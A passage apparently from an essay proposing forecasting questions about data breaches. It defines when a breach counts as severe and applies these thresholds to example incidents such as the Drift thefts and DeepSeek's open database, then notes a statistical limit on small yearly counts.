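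*Of the breaches counted for the first question, will the share that are severe be at least 10 percentage points higher for 2027 than for 2026?*

- A breach is severe if it meets at least one of three conditions across all its victims: somebody took, changed or destroyed data about at least 10,000 people; it affected at least 100 organisations; or it caused confirmed direct losses of at least $10 million in 2026 prices.
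- Data that was only within reach doesn't count.
- If the size is unknown when the waiting period ends, the breach counts as not severe, and the judges publish the number of such cases.

By these rules the Drift thefts would be severe, and so would the Instagram takeovers if the true number is near its upper limit. DeepSeek's open database and McHire would not be, unless someone showed that thieves had accessed the data before the researchers did. Fixed thresholds also stop a single enormous breach from deciding the answer, as it would if the question asked about the average. But the question would need several years of counts to be of much use, because with 20 breaches in one year and 40 in the next, even a rise in the severe share from 20% to 40% would be only about 1.5 standard errors.
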